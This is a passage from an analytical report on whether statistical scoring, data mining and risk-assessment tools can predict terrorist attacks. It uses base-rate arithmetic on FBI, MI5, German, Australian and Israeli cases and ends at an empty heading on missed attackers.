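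Identifying a violent statement is also different from predicting an attack. The raters judged what each quotation expressed, not what its author did next. Only about a quarter of the quotations from people the researchers classed as terrorists received the terrorist label, and more than a fifth read as moderate. To address this, the researchers added a tracker that follows a person's statements over time. They demonstrated it on Osama bin Laden, whose career they already knew.

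A bigger data set does not solve the problem if everyone in it is already an extremist. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of complex models such as random forests. The two studies on extremism had 1,420 cases among 2,328 people, a base rate of 61 per cent. Of the 38 studies, 31 had a high risk of bias, often because the model had too few cases for the number of variables, and only three tested a model on people from another place or period.

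*Risk Matrix for Violent Radicalization* (Ivaskevics and Haller, 2022) describes a model that separated violent from non-violent extremists in the United States with 86.3 per cent accuracy. Of the 2,148 people in the database, 1,240 were violent, so labelling everyone violent would have been correct 58 per cent of the time. Nearly all the non-violent people had also broken the law for their cause, for example by raising money or recruiting. The model was therefore trained to distinguish violent offenders from other offenders, using facts that researchers had gathered after the events.

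If the model is equally accurate for both groups, its likelihood ratio is about 6. Even if it worked as well on the 3,000 referred people from the earlier example as on known extremists, about 0.6 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. In the country of 50 million, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9999 per cent accurate but would miss every attacker.

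### The case against terrorist data mining

The best-known criticism is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006). Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper is the Cato Institute critic who questioned the al-Banna story. They made two connected arguments.

One objection critics have raised is that terrorism has no pattern for software to learn. Credit card companies train their fraud models on thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ in planning and execution. These critics argued that searching for unusual behaviour instead would not help, because terrorists can try to act normally and most unusual people are harmless.

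False alarms would also overwhelm investigators. Flagging 1 per cent of 300 million Americans would produce three million suspects. Jonas and Harper noted that even marketing firms, with far more data, are wrong about more than 90 per cent of the customers they target. They predicted that data mining for terrorists would be "consistently wrong". A wasted leaflet costs perhaps a dollar, but a wasted investigation costs much more and may harm an innocent person.

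One real-life example is Seisint's terrorism score. By one account, the firm's founder listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Only five were September 11 hijackers, so more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong, even with hindsight. Seisint itself said that five of the top 80 names were hijackers, which would mean at least 6 per cent of those 80 were correct.

*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) explains why it is especially hard to train a model to identify lone attackers. Their motives and methods vary so much that a model needs many features to describe them, and every added feature requires more examples. More features also make chance matches more likely, such as a shared shoe size. Adding people from watch lists to the training data would provide more examples, but many of those people are on the lists by mistake.

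Critics' estimates of false alarms differ enormously. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviews the literature and gives the figure in its title as a potential outcome. With one attacker per million people, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, the security expert Bruce Schneier got a billion false alarms per plot by counting a trillion events, such as emails and purchases, instead of people, and assuming that the system would wrongly flag one in a hundred. Both figures follow correctly from their assumptions, but were not measured on a real system.

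Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, made the argument in court as an expert for people challenging the No Fly List, which bars them from boarding aircraft. In *Declaration of Marc Sageman in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, Sageman (2015) counted 120 terrorist incidents in the United States over about a decade. If each is treated as the work of one person, there was one attacker a year for every 27.5 million people, a far lower rate than in the example of 50 attackers among 50 million. He later applied the same reasoning to the wider terrorist watch list, which had about 1.16 million people on it in June 2017, according to *Expert Report of Marc Sageman* (Sageman, 2023).

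Sageman also looked for warning signs by comparing more than 300 people who had carried out political violence in France and England with peers whom the authorities had suspected but who had not turned violent. Only behaviour in the last day or two before the violence, such as acquiring explosives, reliably separated the two groups. Many studies of terrorists lack such a comparison group, so they cannot show whether a common trait is a warning sign. But Sageman called the study exploratory, and his declaration gives no error rates for the individual signs.

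The FBI rejected this approach in *Declaration of John Giacalone* (Giacalone, 2015). Giacalone, who ran the bureau's national security branch, said that officials begin with known or suspected terrorists, not with the general population. He described listing someone as a judgement that the person poses a threat now, not a prediction, and said that relying on a statistical model would carry considerable risk.

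He is right that the general population is the wrong starting point for a list of people already under suspicion, and the worked examples show how much the starting point can matter. But he did not estimate how many listed people would attack if the list did not exist. Calling the decision a judgement about a present threat does not remove the need for that estimate, because officials can be wrong about who poses a threat, and Bayes' rule applies to their judgements as it does to a computer's.

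### Do the replies to this case hold up?

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology policy, replied in detail to Jonas and Harper at a Senate hearing (Taipale 2007, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*). He accepted that a single test applied to everyone would produce mostly false alarms, but said that real systems rank people instead of dividing them into guilty and innocent, and that they work in several stages. A leaflet that draws a response from only 5 per cent of recipients is still a success if the rate would otherwise have been 2.5 per cent.

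**Ranking people requires less precision than accusing them.** A test that catches 75 per cent of attackers and flags 15 per cent of harmless people has a likelihood ratio of 5. It would flag about 450 of the 3,000 referred people. Staff who started with those 450 would find, on average, 2.25 of the 3 attackers, compared with 0.45 if they picked 450 people at random. Jonas himself had written, in a blog post that Taipale quotes, that data mining can be "quite useful for triaging" when a government has too many people to pursue.

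The reply works as long as staff eventually examine everyone. If they examine only the first 450, they never look at the other 2,550 because of their rank, and that group includes 0.75 attackers on average. The FBI's practice of forwarding only social media posts above a threshold has the same effect. Ranking is also much less useful for a whole population, where the same weak test would put 7.5 million harmless adults ahead of the rest.

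Taipale also addressed the lack of examples, suggesting that software could learn to detect more common activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers or buying weapons. This provides more training data, but even a good detector of identity theft will mostly find people who have nothing to do with terrorism. Combining several such detectors helps only if their errors are largely independent.

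Taipale's case for multiple stages also relied on groups. If an early stage misses one member of a cell, investigators can find that person later by following links from the others. Taipale said the method was especially promising where such links were strong, and that real systems needed more research. A lone actor has no links to follow, so if the first stage misses him, investigators can't find him later this way. Jonas and Harper's preferred method, tracing the contacts of known suspects, fails for lone actors for the same reason.

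A profile that is usually wrong can be tolerable if a quick check settles each case. Taipale cites a 1971 court case about a profile of likely hijackers. Only 6 per cent of the passengers whom officers searched because of it were armed, but a search took little time and showed whether someone had a weapon.

Screening online videos is similar. In *Flagging extremist content online*, the AI company Faculty reports that its classifier catches 94 per cent of extremist videos and correctly passes 99.995 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of almost 19,000. On a site with five million uploads a day, it would wrongly flag about 250 of them, and a moderator can watch each one. These are the developer's own figures, but the task is easier than predicting who will attack, since the extremist content is in the video itself.

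No comparable check exists for what a person will do next year. In the country of 50 million, the odds after the first flag are 1 to 1,100, so a follow-up would need a likelihood ratio of 1,100 to make an attack as likely as not. An analyst who reads someone's file can spot a wrong name or an obvious joke, which may clear many people quickly, but cannot rule out that an angry person with extreme views will someday act.

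Officials may therefore find it hard to close a case. Sageman wrote that in his experience the FBI needed little to open an investigation and a great deal to end one, and that it rewarded agents more for finding damaging information than for clearing people. Giacalone denied that such incentives existed. Neither gave figures. If Sageman is right, follow-up that takes little work at first may take much more later.

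**A missed attack is costly.** An attack can kill dozens of people, so it may be worth checking many harmless ones to prevent it. The trade-off has a simple form. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

odds after a flag × harm prevented > harm and expense of one wrong flag

If there is one attacker for every 1,100 harmless people flagged, flagging is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping the attacker outweighs the burden of treating all 1,100 as suspects. A check of existing records could easily meet that condition, but detention or months of surveillance would be much harder to justify. The required precision therefore depends on what officials do with the flag.

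The formula also assumes that acting on the flag stops the attack. Sageman's two examples of people missing from the No Fly List give reason to doubt this. The father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his underwear, had reported him to US authorities. The FBI had interviewed Tamerlan Tsarnaev, the elder of the Boston Marathon bombers. In both cases officials already had a warning but did not recognise how serious it was, so another flag would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Two cases chosen with hindsight cannot show how often this happens.

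False alarms can also cause missed attacks by taking investigators away from better leads. If each of the 50,000 flags took ten hours to check, the work would occupy about 300 people for a year, which is about 11,000 hours for each attacker on the list. An agency with few other leads might accept that, but one with a backlog of credible tips would probably lose more than it gained.

In *Dataveillance and the False-Positive Paradox*, Parra-Arnau and Castelluccia propose a measure of a monitoring programme's total cost and study a detector designed to minimise it. Applying any such measure to a real programme requires data on error rates and costs, which agencies rarely publish. When a senator asked for evidence that data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007) replied, in written answers for *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, that secrecy made it difficult even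 to tell which programmes used data mining.

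## How are people already known to the authorities scored?

The authorities knew of many attackers before they struck. *Attacks in London and Manchester* (2017), by David Anderson, a former reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, cites a count of the people responsible for 269 Islamist terrorist offences in the country between 1998 and 2015. MI5, the domestic security service, already knew of 48 per cent of those people. A service like MI5 has files on thousands of people but only enough staff to watch some of them, so it often has to rank them.

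Authorities assess people they already know about in two main ways. In statistical scoring, an official answers set questions about a person and a formula turns the answers into a number or category. In structured professional judgement, a trained assessor works through a list of factors without adding them up. The assessor decides how much each factor matters for that person, then describes what the person might do and how to prevent it.

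Statistical methods predict violence more reliably than clinical intuition, as Clesle, Knäble and Rettenberger (2024) note in *Risk and Threat Assessment Instruments for Violent Extremism*, a review of nine tools. But a formula leaves out any fact that is not among its inputs. An assessor using structured judgement can consider unusual facts, though another assessor might weigh them differently.

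### The FBI's survey

In autumn 2015 the FBI introduced a scoring system called "Indicators of Mobilization to Violence". The Intercept obtained a classified document about it roughly a year and a half later. The bureau's case management system prompts counterterrorism agents to answer 48 questions about a suspect and to update the answers as they learn more. Some questions concern obvious preparation for an attack, such as trying to acquire bomb-making materials. Others cover whether the suspect plays paintball, uses encryption, was recently humiliated or has changed in appearance.

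The answers produce several scores from 0 to 100 for the suspect's mobilisation (how likely a violent act is) and radicalisation (how committed he or she is to a violent ideology). The formula compares the suspect with past FBI subjects, including some who never turned to violence, which is a strength. But the document does not describe the method in detail, and the FBI did not answer The Intercept's specific questions, so outsiders cannot tell how many violent cases the scores are based on.

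The past cases may also be misleading. The FBI often uses sting operations against terrorism suspects. If it counts people caught in stings as having mobilised, the formula will partly reflect whom undercover agents can persuade. Some people in the non-violent group may have stayed peaceful only because agents intervened.

The document warns agents that high scores "do not provide conclusive evidence" of future violence and are for comparison only. It also suggests using the scores to help decide "where to focus available resources", so a suspect with a high score may face more surveillance.

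The FBI believes prosecutors need not disclose the score at trial because it is based on evidence the court already has. Defence lawyers told The Intercept that judges should decide this. One of them, Joshua Dratel, said prosecutors might have to hand over a score that helped the defence. A low mobilisation score would be an example.

It is unclear whether agents still fill in the survey. A public booklet, *US Violent Extremist Mobilization Indicators* (2025), lists warning signs based on dozens of FBI terrorism investigations, but it is a guide to when to contact the police and does not show that the scoring continues.

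### What four other tools produce

| Tool | Who fills it in, and about whom | What comes out | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR-iTE | Trained German police, about Islamists they already know | "High" or "moderate" risk | A case conference and closer police attention |
| TRAP-18 | Police, probation staff and clinicians, about people who already cause concern | No risk level, but a priority and possible scenarios | Monitoring and a plan to manage the case |
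| VERA-2R | Trained and licensed assessors, about suspects and offenders | "Low", "medium" or "high" risk, with a written judgement | Treatment, supervision or, in Australia, detention after a sentence ends |
| ERG22+ | Forensic psychologists and experienced probation officers, mainly about convicted extremists in Britain | Ratings of engagement, intent and capability | Decisions on sentence planning, parole, release and recall |

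RADAR-iTE is the only statistical tool of the four. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office developed it with the University of Constance. The current version has 59 factors, most of them secret. The assessor adds one point for each risk factor and subtracts one for each protective factor, and a total above the threshold means "high risk". Certain red flags also put a person in that category whatever the total. A combination of protective factors can produce a green flag, which ends the assessments. The rules do not allow the assessor to overrule the result.

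Police have used RADAR-iTE only for people they had already classed as potential attackers or as "relevant persons", according to an older paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. A working group of security agencies at their joint counterterrorism centre discusses the people rated.

The two methods are less distinct in practice. ERG22+ has no official total, but Clesle and colleagues report that users often add up the factors they find. The resulting score has no tested threshold.

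VERA-2R, a tool for assessing the risk of violent extremism, has 34 factors covering beliefs, social contacts, history, motivation and protective influences. In Australia, it informs assessments for continuing detention orders, which keep people convicted of terrorism in prison after they have served their sentences (Belton and Cherney, 2024, *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*).

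### How well the tools work

Researchers usually test whether different assessors using the same tool reach the same result, and whether the results distinguish people who turned violent from people who did not. A common measure of how well a tool distinguishes them is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen violent person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1.

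In a sample of 117 people, RADAR-iTE separated high-risk from moderate-risk cases with an AUC of 0.76, and its revised version did so with an AUC of 0.78. An earlier examination had already put people in those categories, so the results show fair agreement with that examination and are not evidence that the tool predicts attacks.

A 2020 study by Böckler and colleagues, summarised by Clesle and colleagues, tested TRAP-18 more directly by counting how many of its 18 items applied to violent and non-violent Islamists in Germany. Nine or more items applied to 65 per cent of the violent people and 5 per cent of the non-violent people, a likelihood ratio of 13. Of all those with nine or more, 81 per cent were violent.

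That precision depends on the sample, in which about a quarter of people were violent. Among the 3,000 referred people in the earlier example, 3 of whom will attack, about 1.3 per cent of flags would be correct at the same likelihood ratio. The researchers also set the threshold in the same study, which tends to make a tool look more accurate than it is. TRAP-18's official instructions do not include a total score, so the study tested a use that its developer does not recommend.

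Most of the published evidence on ERG22+ concerns how often raters agree. Two raters gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time, but Clesle and colleagues report no test of whether the ratings predict violence.

*Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, by Corner and Taylor of the Australian National University, is the most detailed examination of VERA-2R. It also tests Radar, an Australian tool separate from Germany's RADAR-iTE. Corner and Taylor had assessors rate summaries of 46 real cases, with any mention of violent acts removed. The cases included violent extremists, non-violent extremists and members of non-political groups. In 14 cases, they also varied the person's ideology to see whether it affected the ratings.

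VERA-2R predicted poorly and Radar predicted well, but neither produced acceptable agreement between assessors. Corner and Taylor suspect that Radar did better partly because assessors relied on their own knowledge and experience instead of the tool. They caution that results would probably differ outside an experiment. Bad weather in Canberra also reduced the number of participants.

Belton and Cherney used VERA-2R to rate 50 Australian extremist offenders themselves. Unlike the other study, they found good agreement between raters, but two researchers working on the same project may agree more easily than a larger group of assessors. Both studies found that VERA-2R predicts poorly, which matters most for decisions about detention.

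The New Daily (2023) reported that Australia's Department of Home Affairs received Corner and Taylor's report in 2020 and was still defending both tools three years later. It also reported that the tools did no better than a coin flip, which does not match the result for Radar. The government had not given the report to offenders' lawyers, its own experts or the state of New South Wales, which uses VERA-2R to seek post-sentence orders, according to a Guardian Australia article republished by the AI Incident Database.

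Corner and Taylor note that a tool with weak predictions may still help staff plan supervision, though they did not test this. That is a reasonable defence of using VERA-2R to choose a treatment programme, but a much weaker justification for holding someone in prison because of what they might do.

### Which warning signs carry information

Scoring people is difficult partly because researchers have found too many risk factors. Corner and Taylor counted more than 1,500 variables with a statistical link to radicalisation or violent extremism. Only social networks, being male and being young were consistent themes across the studies. Sex and age do little to narrow down who poses a risk, and social networks may be less useful for assessing lone actors.

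Michael Jensen, who co-wrote an American study of about 1,400 extremists, told The Intercept that the recurring risk factors are present in "the lives of millions of people who will never radicalize". The study linked violence most closely to having a criminal history and belonging to a small, close-knit group of extremists.

One team measured how common indicators from lone-actor terrorism cases are in the general public by surveying 2,108 people. It compared the results with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists, who more often showed ways of thinking that might make them susceptible and moral views that support crime or violence. The comparison is imperfect because the public described themselves, whereas researchers coded the terrorists' lives from other information. The same indicators may be much more common among suspects already in police files than in the general public.

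Recent behaviour seems more informative than background. In research on TRAP-18, its eight warning behaviours separated violent from non-violent Islamists better than its ten longer-standing characteristics. This fits Sageman's finding that only behaviour shortly before an attack reliably distinguished the attackers. But such behaviour may begin long after an assessor has completed the form, or after a service has stopped watching the person.

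### MI5's closed cases

In 2017 MI5 had about 3,000 active "subjects of interest" and more than 20,000 closed ones, people it had investigated but no longer considered a threat to national security. Two of the closed subjects carried out attacks that spring. Khalid Masood, whose file MI5 had closed in 2012, killed five people at Westminster in March. Anderson found that MI5 and the police had no reason to expect the attack.

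The second was Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on 22 May. MI5 had developed an automated process to search its data for closed subjects whose activity deserved another look, and it picked out Abedi among a small number of names. MI5's lawyer told the public inquiry that this was a "data-washing exercise" in which Abedi's name had hit a "priority indicator", according to ITV News' *Details of MI5 file on Manchester Arena bomber revealed to inquiry* (2020). Officials had arranged to discuss the names on 31 May, nine days after the attack.

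MI5 had also received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi in the preceding months, and judged that neither concerned terrorism. It told Anderson that an investigation would probably not have stopped him. But Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, saw a "real possibility" that further action would have produced useful intelligence, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Independent reported that he also accused MI5 of "retrospective justification" of its decisions.

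*2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take* (Anderson, 2019) reports that MI5 and the police had changed how they handled closed cases by January 2019. Before closing a file, they now check the person against set thresholds and assign a risk category based on behavioural research. More closed subjects get regular checks against police records, and some of these checks are automatic. New intelligence about a closed subject, which could previously go unread, is now assessed in the same way as a new threat. MI5 also continued to refine the automated process, and better data searches led it to reopen some investigations.

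Staff must examine the extra leads from these changes by hand, which may take them away from more urgent investigations. Anderson could not say whether the leads were good enough to justify this effort, and he could not measure the effect on attacks because completed attacks are so rare. In a pilot scheme, MI5 and the police shared information about newly closed, high-risk subjects with councils and other agencies. Only 10 to 20 per cent of those assessed showed more than minimal changes in behaviour, which surprised the officials involved.

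### Prevent and the Southport attack

Prevent is the British programme for steering people away from terrorism. Teachers, police officers and others can refer someone to it, and the more serious cases go to a Channel panel, where several agencies agree on support. In July 2024, a 17-year-old boy murdered three girls at a dance workshop in Southport. A school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021.

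On all three occasions Prevent declined to send his case to a Channel panel. The Southport Inquiry (2026) concluded that Prevent should have sent it, given what counterterrorism police ought to have known. Officials dismissed the concerns partly because he expressed no clear ideology, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies*. According to The MJ, a local government magazine, an earlier official review had found that his obsession with extreme violence and the repeated referrals should have counted even without a clear ideology.

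The Inquiry's main finding was that no agency took responsibility for the danger he posed to others. Agencies also failed to share information or record it properly. In June 2019 he said at school that the Manchester Arena bombing was a "good battle", but other agencies did not hear of it until December, and then failed to record it properly. His school did not share his browsing history with Prevent for the first referral.

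In March 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The Inquiry judged that officers who knew his history would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have learned of the ricin seeds he had bought and the terrorist material on his computer. A critic in Middle East Eye argues that the Inquiry did not look closely enough at how officials managed Prevent referrals.

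### Would a score have helped?

MI5 had something close to a score for Abedi, and it correctly flagged him. Responding faster might have helped more than improving the formula. But the number of other people flagged is not public, so this one correct result is little evidence of how precise the process was.

Scoring every closed subject with TRAP-18 would have been much less practical. With the error rates from the German study, it would have flagged about 1,000 of the 20,000, a third as many people as MI5 was actively investigating, and, on average, 1.3 of the two attackers. Assessors would also have needed fresh information on all 20,000 to look for recent warning behaviours.

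The case of Khuram Butt, who led the London Bridge attack in June 2017, shows the limits of rating someone under active investigation. In 2015 officials rated him a medium risk as a lone actor because they judged his intent strong but his capability weak. Less than three weeks before the attack they changed this to "unresolved", meaning they needed more intelligence. He and two other men then killed eight people with a hired van and knives, an attack that required little capability.

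These failures do not show that ranking is useless, because looking only at completed attacks leaves out the plots that were foiled. Anderson points out that most of the people behind the 20 Islamist plots foiled in the preceding four years were under active investigation, which was generally how the authorities discovered the plots.

In the Southport case, a tool that gave much weight to ideology could have made the same mistake as the officials. A simple count of violent incidents and referrals might have done better, but only if someone had first put the scattered records in one file. Whether the count would have singled out the attacker depends on how many other children had similar records and never attacked anyone. The Inquiry has asked that its second phase, due to report in spring 2027, consider a shared risk-assessment tool for public services, according to Local Government Lawyer's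 *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi agency arrangement*. The tool's designers would need records of such children to set a sensible threshold.

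## What did Israel's search for lone attackers do, and did it work?

On 3 October 2015 a young Palestinian, Mohanad Halabi, stabbed two Israelis to death in Jerusalem. This began a wave of about 340 attacks by lone Palestinians that lasted until October 2016, according to Chorev's *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel*. Most of the attackers used knives, and some drove cars into people. Many were teenagers whom Israel's security services had never heard of, whereas MI5 had files on Masood and Abedi.

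Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command, later wrote that he and his colleagues went "from funeral to funeral". He thought traditional intelligence agencies were helpless against someone who picks up a kitchen knife and may not have known the day before that he would do so. An officer who served under Sariel said he responded by "tracking everyone, all the time". Both accounts appear in +972 Magazine's August 2025 investigation, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

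The idea depended on many lone attackers explaining themselves on social media before an attack. Ganor (2019), in *Artificial or Human*, explains that they do this because they have nobody to publicise the attack for them. Armed groups tell their members to keep quiet beforehand because the group will publicise the attack afterwards.

### What went into the search

The Jewish Press (2016) reported that by March 2016 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had worked with the army on an algorithm that reacted to certain words, mostly in Facebook posts. One of these "tripwire" phrases was "the sword of Allah", according to an Economist article cited by Rogers (2017).

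Besides keywords, the search used general profiles of attackers. An intelligence officer briefed journalists in July 2016, and Haaretz used a recording of the briefing in an investigation reproduced in AURDIP's *The Facebook arrests*. Dozens of intelligence officers had studied the early attackers, interrogated some of them and drawn up three or four profiles. The typical attacker was under 25. About 40 per cent had personal troubles, such as family conflict or a forced marriage, and officers believed that some saw martyrdom as an honourable form of suicide. The profiles also covered security records and relatives' involvement in terrorism. They included home town because about half of the attacks came from a handful of West Bank villages and East Jerusalem neighbourhoods.

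Gilad Erdan, the public security minister, described similar inputs two years later. A team from his ministry, the Justice Ministry and the Shin Bet combined violent posts with a person's age, home town and "other supporting evidence", according to *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* (2018), an Associated Press report carried by the Inquirer. Erdan said that "the algorithm leads you to suspect someone".

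How the software weighed these inputs is secret. Haaretz removed passages about the system at the military censor's request. The officer's account mentions no comparison between the attackers and young people from the same villages who never attacked anyone.

The same gap weakens a Shin Bet expert report that prosecutors used in a military court in February 2016. According to the report, 70 per cent of attackers with social media accounts had posted "extreme and irregular" content. That figure helps identify attackers only if a much smaller share of harmless users posted such content. In a Palestinian survey from December 2014, 78 per cent of respondents supported the increase in attempts to stab or run over Israelis, so sympathetic posts were probably common.

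### What happened after a flag

Intelligence officers met almost daily to decide what to do about the people the system flagged. The officer at the briefing insisted that "you still need an analyst", since the army could not arrest every troubled 16-year-old from a village that attackers had come from.

In April 2017, Amos Harel of Haaretz gave the most detailed account of the results. Israel had identified about 2,200 Palestinians at some stage of deciding on or preparing an attack. According to a summary in The Jewish Press (2017), Israel arrested about 400 of them and passed the names of another 400 to the Palestinian Authority, whose security forces warned them. Soldiers and Shin Bet officers visited the remaining 1,400 or so to warn them, and also spoke to their parents.

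One arrest is good evidence that the system could work. In March 2016 border police stopped a taxi on its way to Tapuah Junction, a frequent target, and found a 17-year-old girl carrying a knife. The officer said the system had flagged her because of signs that she had problems with her parents and might be depressed.

Other arrests uncovered no weapon or plan. Su'ad Zariqat, a 29-year-old widow from near Hebron, had posted a picture of her husband, who had died in a road accident, with the words "May God unite us in heaven." Soldiers arrested her in December 2015, and she spent eight months in administrative detention, which is detention without trial on evidence the detainee mostly cannot see. She had served a prison term in 2008 for contacts with hostile organisations. Haaretz found that she matched the army's profile but did not establish that software had picked her out.

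If there was enough evidence, prosecutors instead charged people suspected of being potential attackers with incitement. Maurice Hirsch, the chief military prosecutor in the West Bank until 2016, told Haaretz that most of the criminal cases against such people involved incitement charges. Military courts there heard 160 to 170 cases of incitement on social media between October 2015 and the end of 2016. Convictions in these cases are little evidence that the predictions were accurate, because a court can convict someone of incitement without deciding whether that person would have attacked.

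### The official figures

Nadav Argaman, the head of the Shin Bet, gave the best-known total in June 2017, but reports of his speech differ on the period it covers. The Algemeiner's *Shin Bet Chief* (2017) quotes him as saying that Israel had located more than 2,000 potential lone terrorists "since the beginning of 2016". Rogers, reporting the same speech for Fox News, has him saying that Israel had thwarted that many "last year". Sources also disagree on the period for Harel's figure of 2,200. The Haaretz investigation says a little over a year, while *Israeli Monitoring of Social Media Thwarts Terror Attacks by 2,200 Palestinians* (Harel, 2017), a summary of his article, says less than a year.

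The yearly totals published in 2018 conflict much more seriously. The Jerusalem Post (2018) and Israel365 News' *Israeli Security Services Turn to Data Mining to Anticipate “Unorganized Threats”* (2018) reported on Argaman's figures within weeks of each other. The table compares their totals with two official counts of attacks that did happen.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018, to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential lone attacks stopped (The Jerusalem Post) | 400 | 1,100 | no figure |
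| Potential lone attackers stopped (Israel365 News) | 2,200 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Attacks carried out (Shin Bet, in The Jerusalem Post) | 108 | 54 | no figure |
| "Serious attacks" (Erdan's ministry, in Inquirer) | 170 | 90 | 25 |

Both counts of completed attacks roughly halve from 2016 to 2017, though they differ in size. Over the same period, one count of potential attackers nearly triples and the other falls by more than a third. An official could present either change as a success, the rise as better detection and the fall as deterrence. The 2016 counts of potential attackers may differ because the 400 includes only people whom Israel arrested, while the 2,200 also includes those who got a warning. No official has confirmed this, and it would not explain the figures for 2017.

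Erdan gave a much lower figure in June 2018, when he said that the system had caught over 200 people who confessed to planning attacks. His figure uses the narrowest definition and is therefore the most informative, though he did not say what period it covered. Hanan Ashrawi, a senior Palestinian official, replied that anyone can be pressured into confessing to anything.

The official number of successes ranges from about 200 to more than 2,000, depending on the definition of success. The Jerusalem Post reported that officials in several other countries refuse to cite such statistics to their parliaments because they find the term "potential attacker" too vague.

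### Would these people have attacked?

If the Shin Bet warns a boy and he stays at home, the absence of an attack doesn't show whether he dropped a plan or never had one. The officer at the July 2016 briefing said that a week before the attack, "the kid doesn't know that he is a terrorist ...". An interrogator may therefore find no plan at that point.

The larger totals can't be counts of prevented attacks. The Foreign Ministry counted 80 attempted attacks in October 2015, the worst month of the wave, and a whole year at that rate would have produced 960. For all 2,200 people to have been real attackers, attacks over the following year would have had to come at more than twice that rate. Attackers did imitate one another, so the wave could have grown, but it is much more likely that most of the 2,200 would never have attacked anyone.

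Yisrael Katz, then the intelligence minister, told Haaretz that the system had prevented hundreds of attacks. He accepted that some of those arrested might not have decided to attack and called them "borderline cases". He cited the fall in violence as evidence, saying "Arrests were made, terror attacks went down, that means these are the folks".

Katz's argument may show that mass arrests and warnings work, but it cannot show that the software picked the right people. If an army arrests or warns many young men from the villages where attackers come from, attacks may fall even if it picks the men at random. The number of Palestinian prisoners with no link to an armed group rose from 648 to 1,038 in the first months of the violence in 2015.

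The timing also casts doubt on the official claim. From April 2016 there were fewer than 20 attempted attacks a month, about three-quarters below the peak. The keyword search already existed by then, and security forces credited it with stopping dozens of attacks. But the big-data system was still under development in August 2016, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel's Latest Weapon Against Lone Terrorists* (2016). Whichever reported period is correct, Israel probably identified most of the 2,200 people after most of the decline. The search could have helped to keep attacks low and reduce them further in 2017 and 2018, but it is a poor explanation for the steepest part of the decline.

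Harel's report gives other reasons for the fall in attacks. More Palestinians had concluded that the attacks were achieving nothing politically and were getting many young people killed. The Palestinian Authority had also decided to work with Israel to warn young people. A wave of attacks that spreads by imitation can also die down when fewer people are left to imitate.

### What a fair test would need

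The easiest figure to produce would be the number of attackers the system had flagged before they struck. The Shin Bet could compare its old flags with the names of everyone who carried out an attack in 2016 and 2017, without guessing what anybody would have done. The figure would understate the system's ability to detect attackers, because it would leave out those the system helped to stop, but it would show how many the system missed.

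Measuring false alarms is harder, since officials can hardly ignore people with high scores to see whether they attack. They could instead compare people just above the threshold, who got a warning, with people just below it, who did not but should otherwise be very similar. If both groups carried out equally few attacks, neither the threshold nor the warnings would have achieved much. Because attacks are so rare, the comparison would need a great many people or a substitute outcome, such as a later arrest with a weapon. Outside reviewers who did not know the scores could also judge how many arrests turned up a weapon or a specific plan.

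When Erdan announced his results in 2018, there were no figures on how many innocent people the system had misidentified. The closest thing to a public test is *Faces of radicalism* (2020), by Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They started with 150 lone attackers from 2014 to 2018 and found 48 whose Facebook profiles were fully public. They matched each attacker with two men of about the same age from the same town, usually the attacker's Facebook friends, who had written at least one radical post but had not attacked anyone. They then compared what both groups had posted in the 100 days before each attack.

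The attackers wrote less and shared more than the other men. Text posts made up 18 per cent of their output, against 31 per cent of the other men's, and shared posts made up 33 per cent, against 15 per cent. More than half of the attackers had posted about an earlier attack by a Facebook friend, compared with 22 per cent of the others. In *Bark Vs. Bite*, a summary of the early findings, Wolfowicz concluded that "those who bark the loudest are the least likely to bite". If so, a keyword search would tend to find the wrong people.

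The researchers' main model identified 28 of the 48 attackers and wrongly flagged 11 of the 96 other men, a likelihood ratio of about 5. They cite an estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of radicals ever commit terrorism. If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, about one flag in 20 would be correct. With a stricter threshold, the model identified 18 attackers and wrongly flagged two other men, a ratio of 18. At the same 1 per cent rate, about 15 per cent of those flags would be correct. Wrongly flagging one more man would cut the ratio to 12. The researchers report no test on anyone outside these 144 people.

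Wolfowicz and colleagues compared attackers with angry people from the same streets, which makes their study's design much better than most in this field. The study does not test the Shin Bet's system, which had access to far more than public Facebook profiles. It does mention reports that the Israeli approach produced hundreds of false positives, many of which led to false arrests.

Wolfowicz's slides, *Social Media*, are more favourable. They cite claims of 800 arrests, 400 of them of terrorists, which would mean that half of the arrests were correct. But the two numbers come from different publications and may not describe the same group, and it is unclear how anyone decided that the 400 were terrorists. Wolfowicz credits the combination of online detection and in-person warnings, and rates it well above automated detection alone.

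### The attackers it missed

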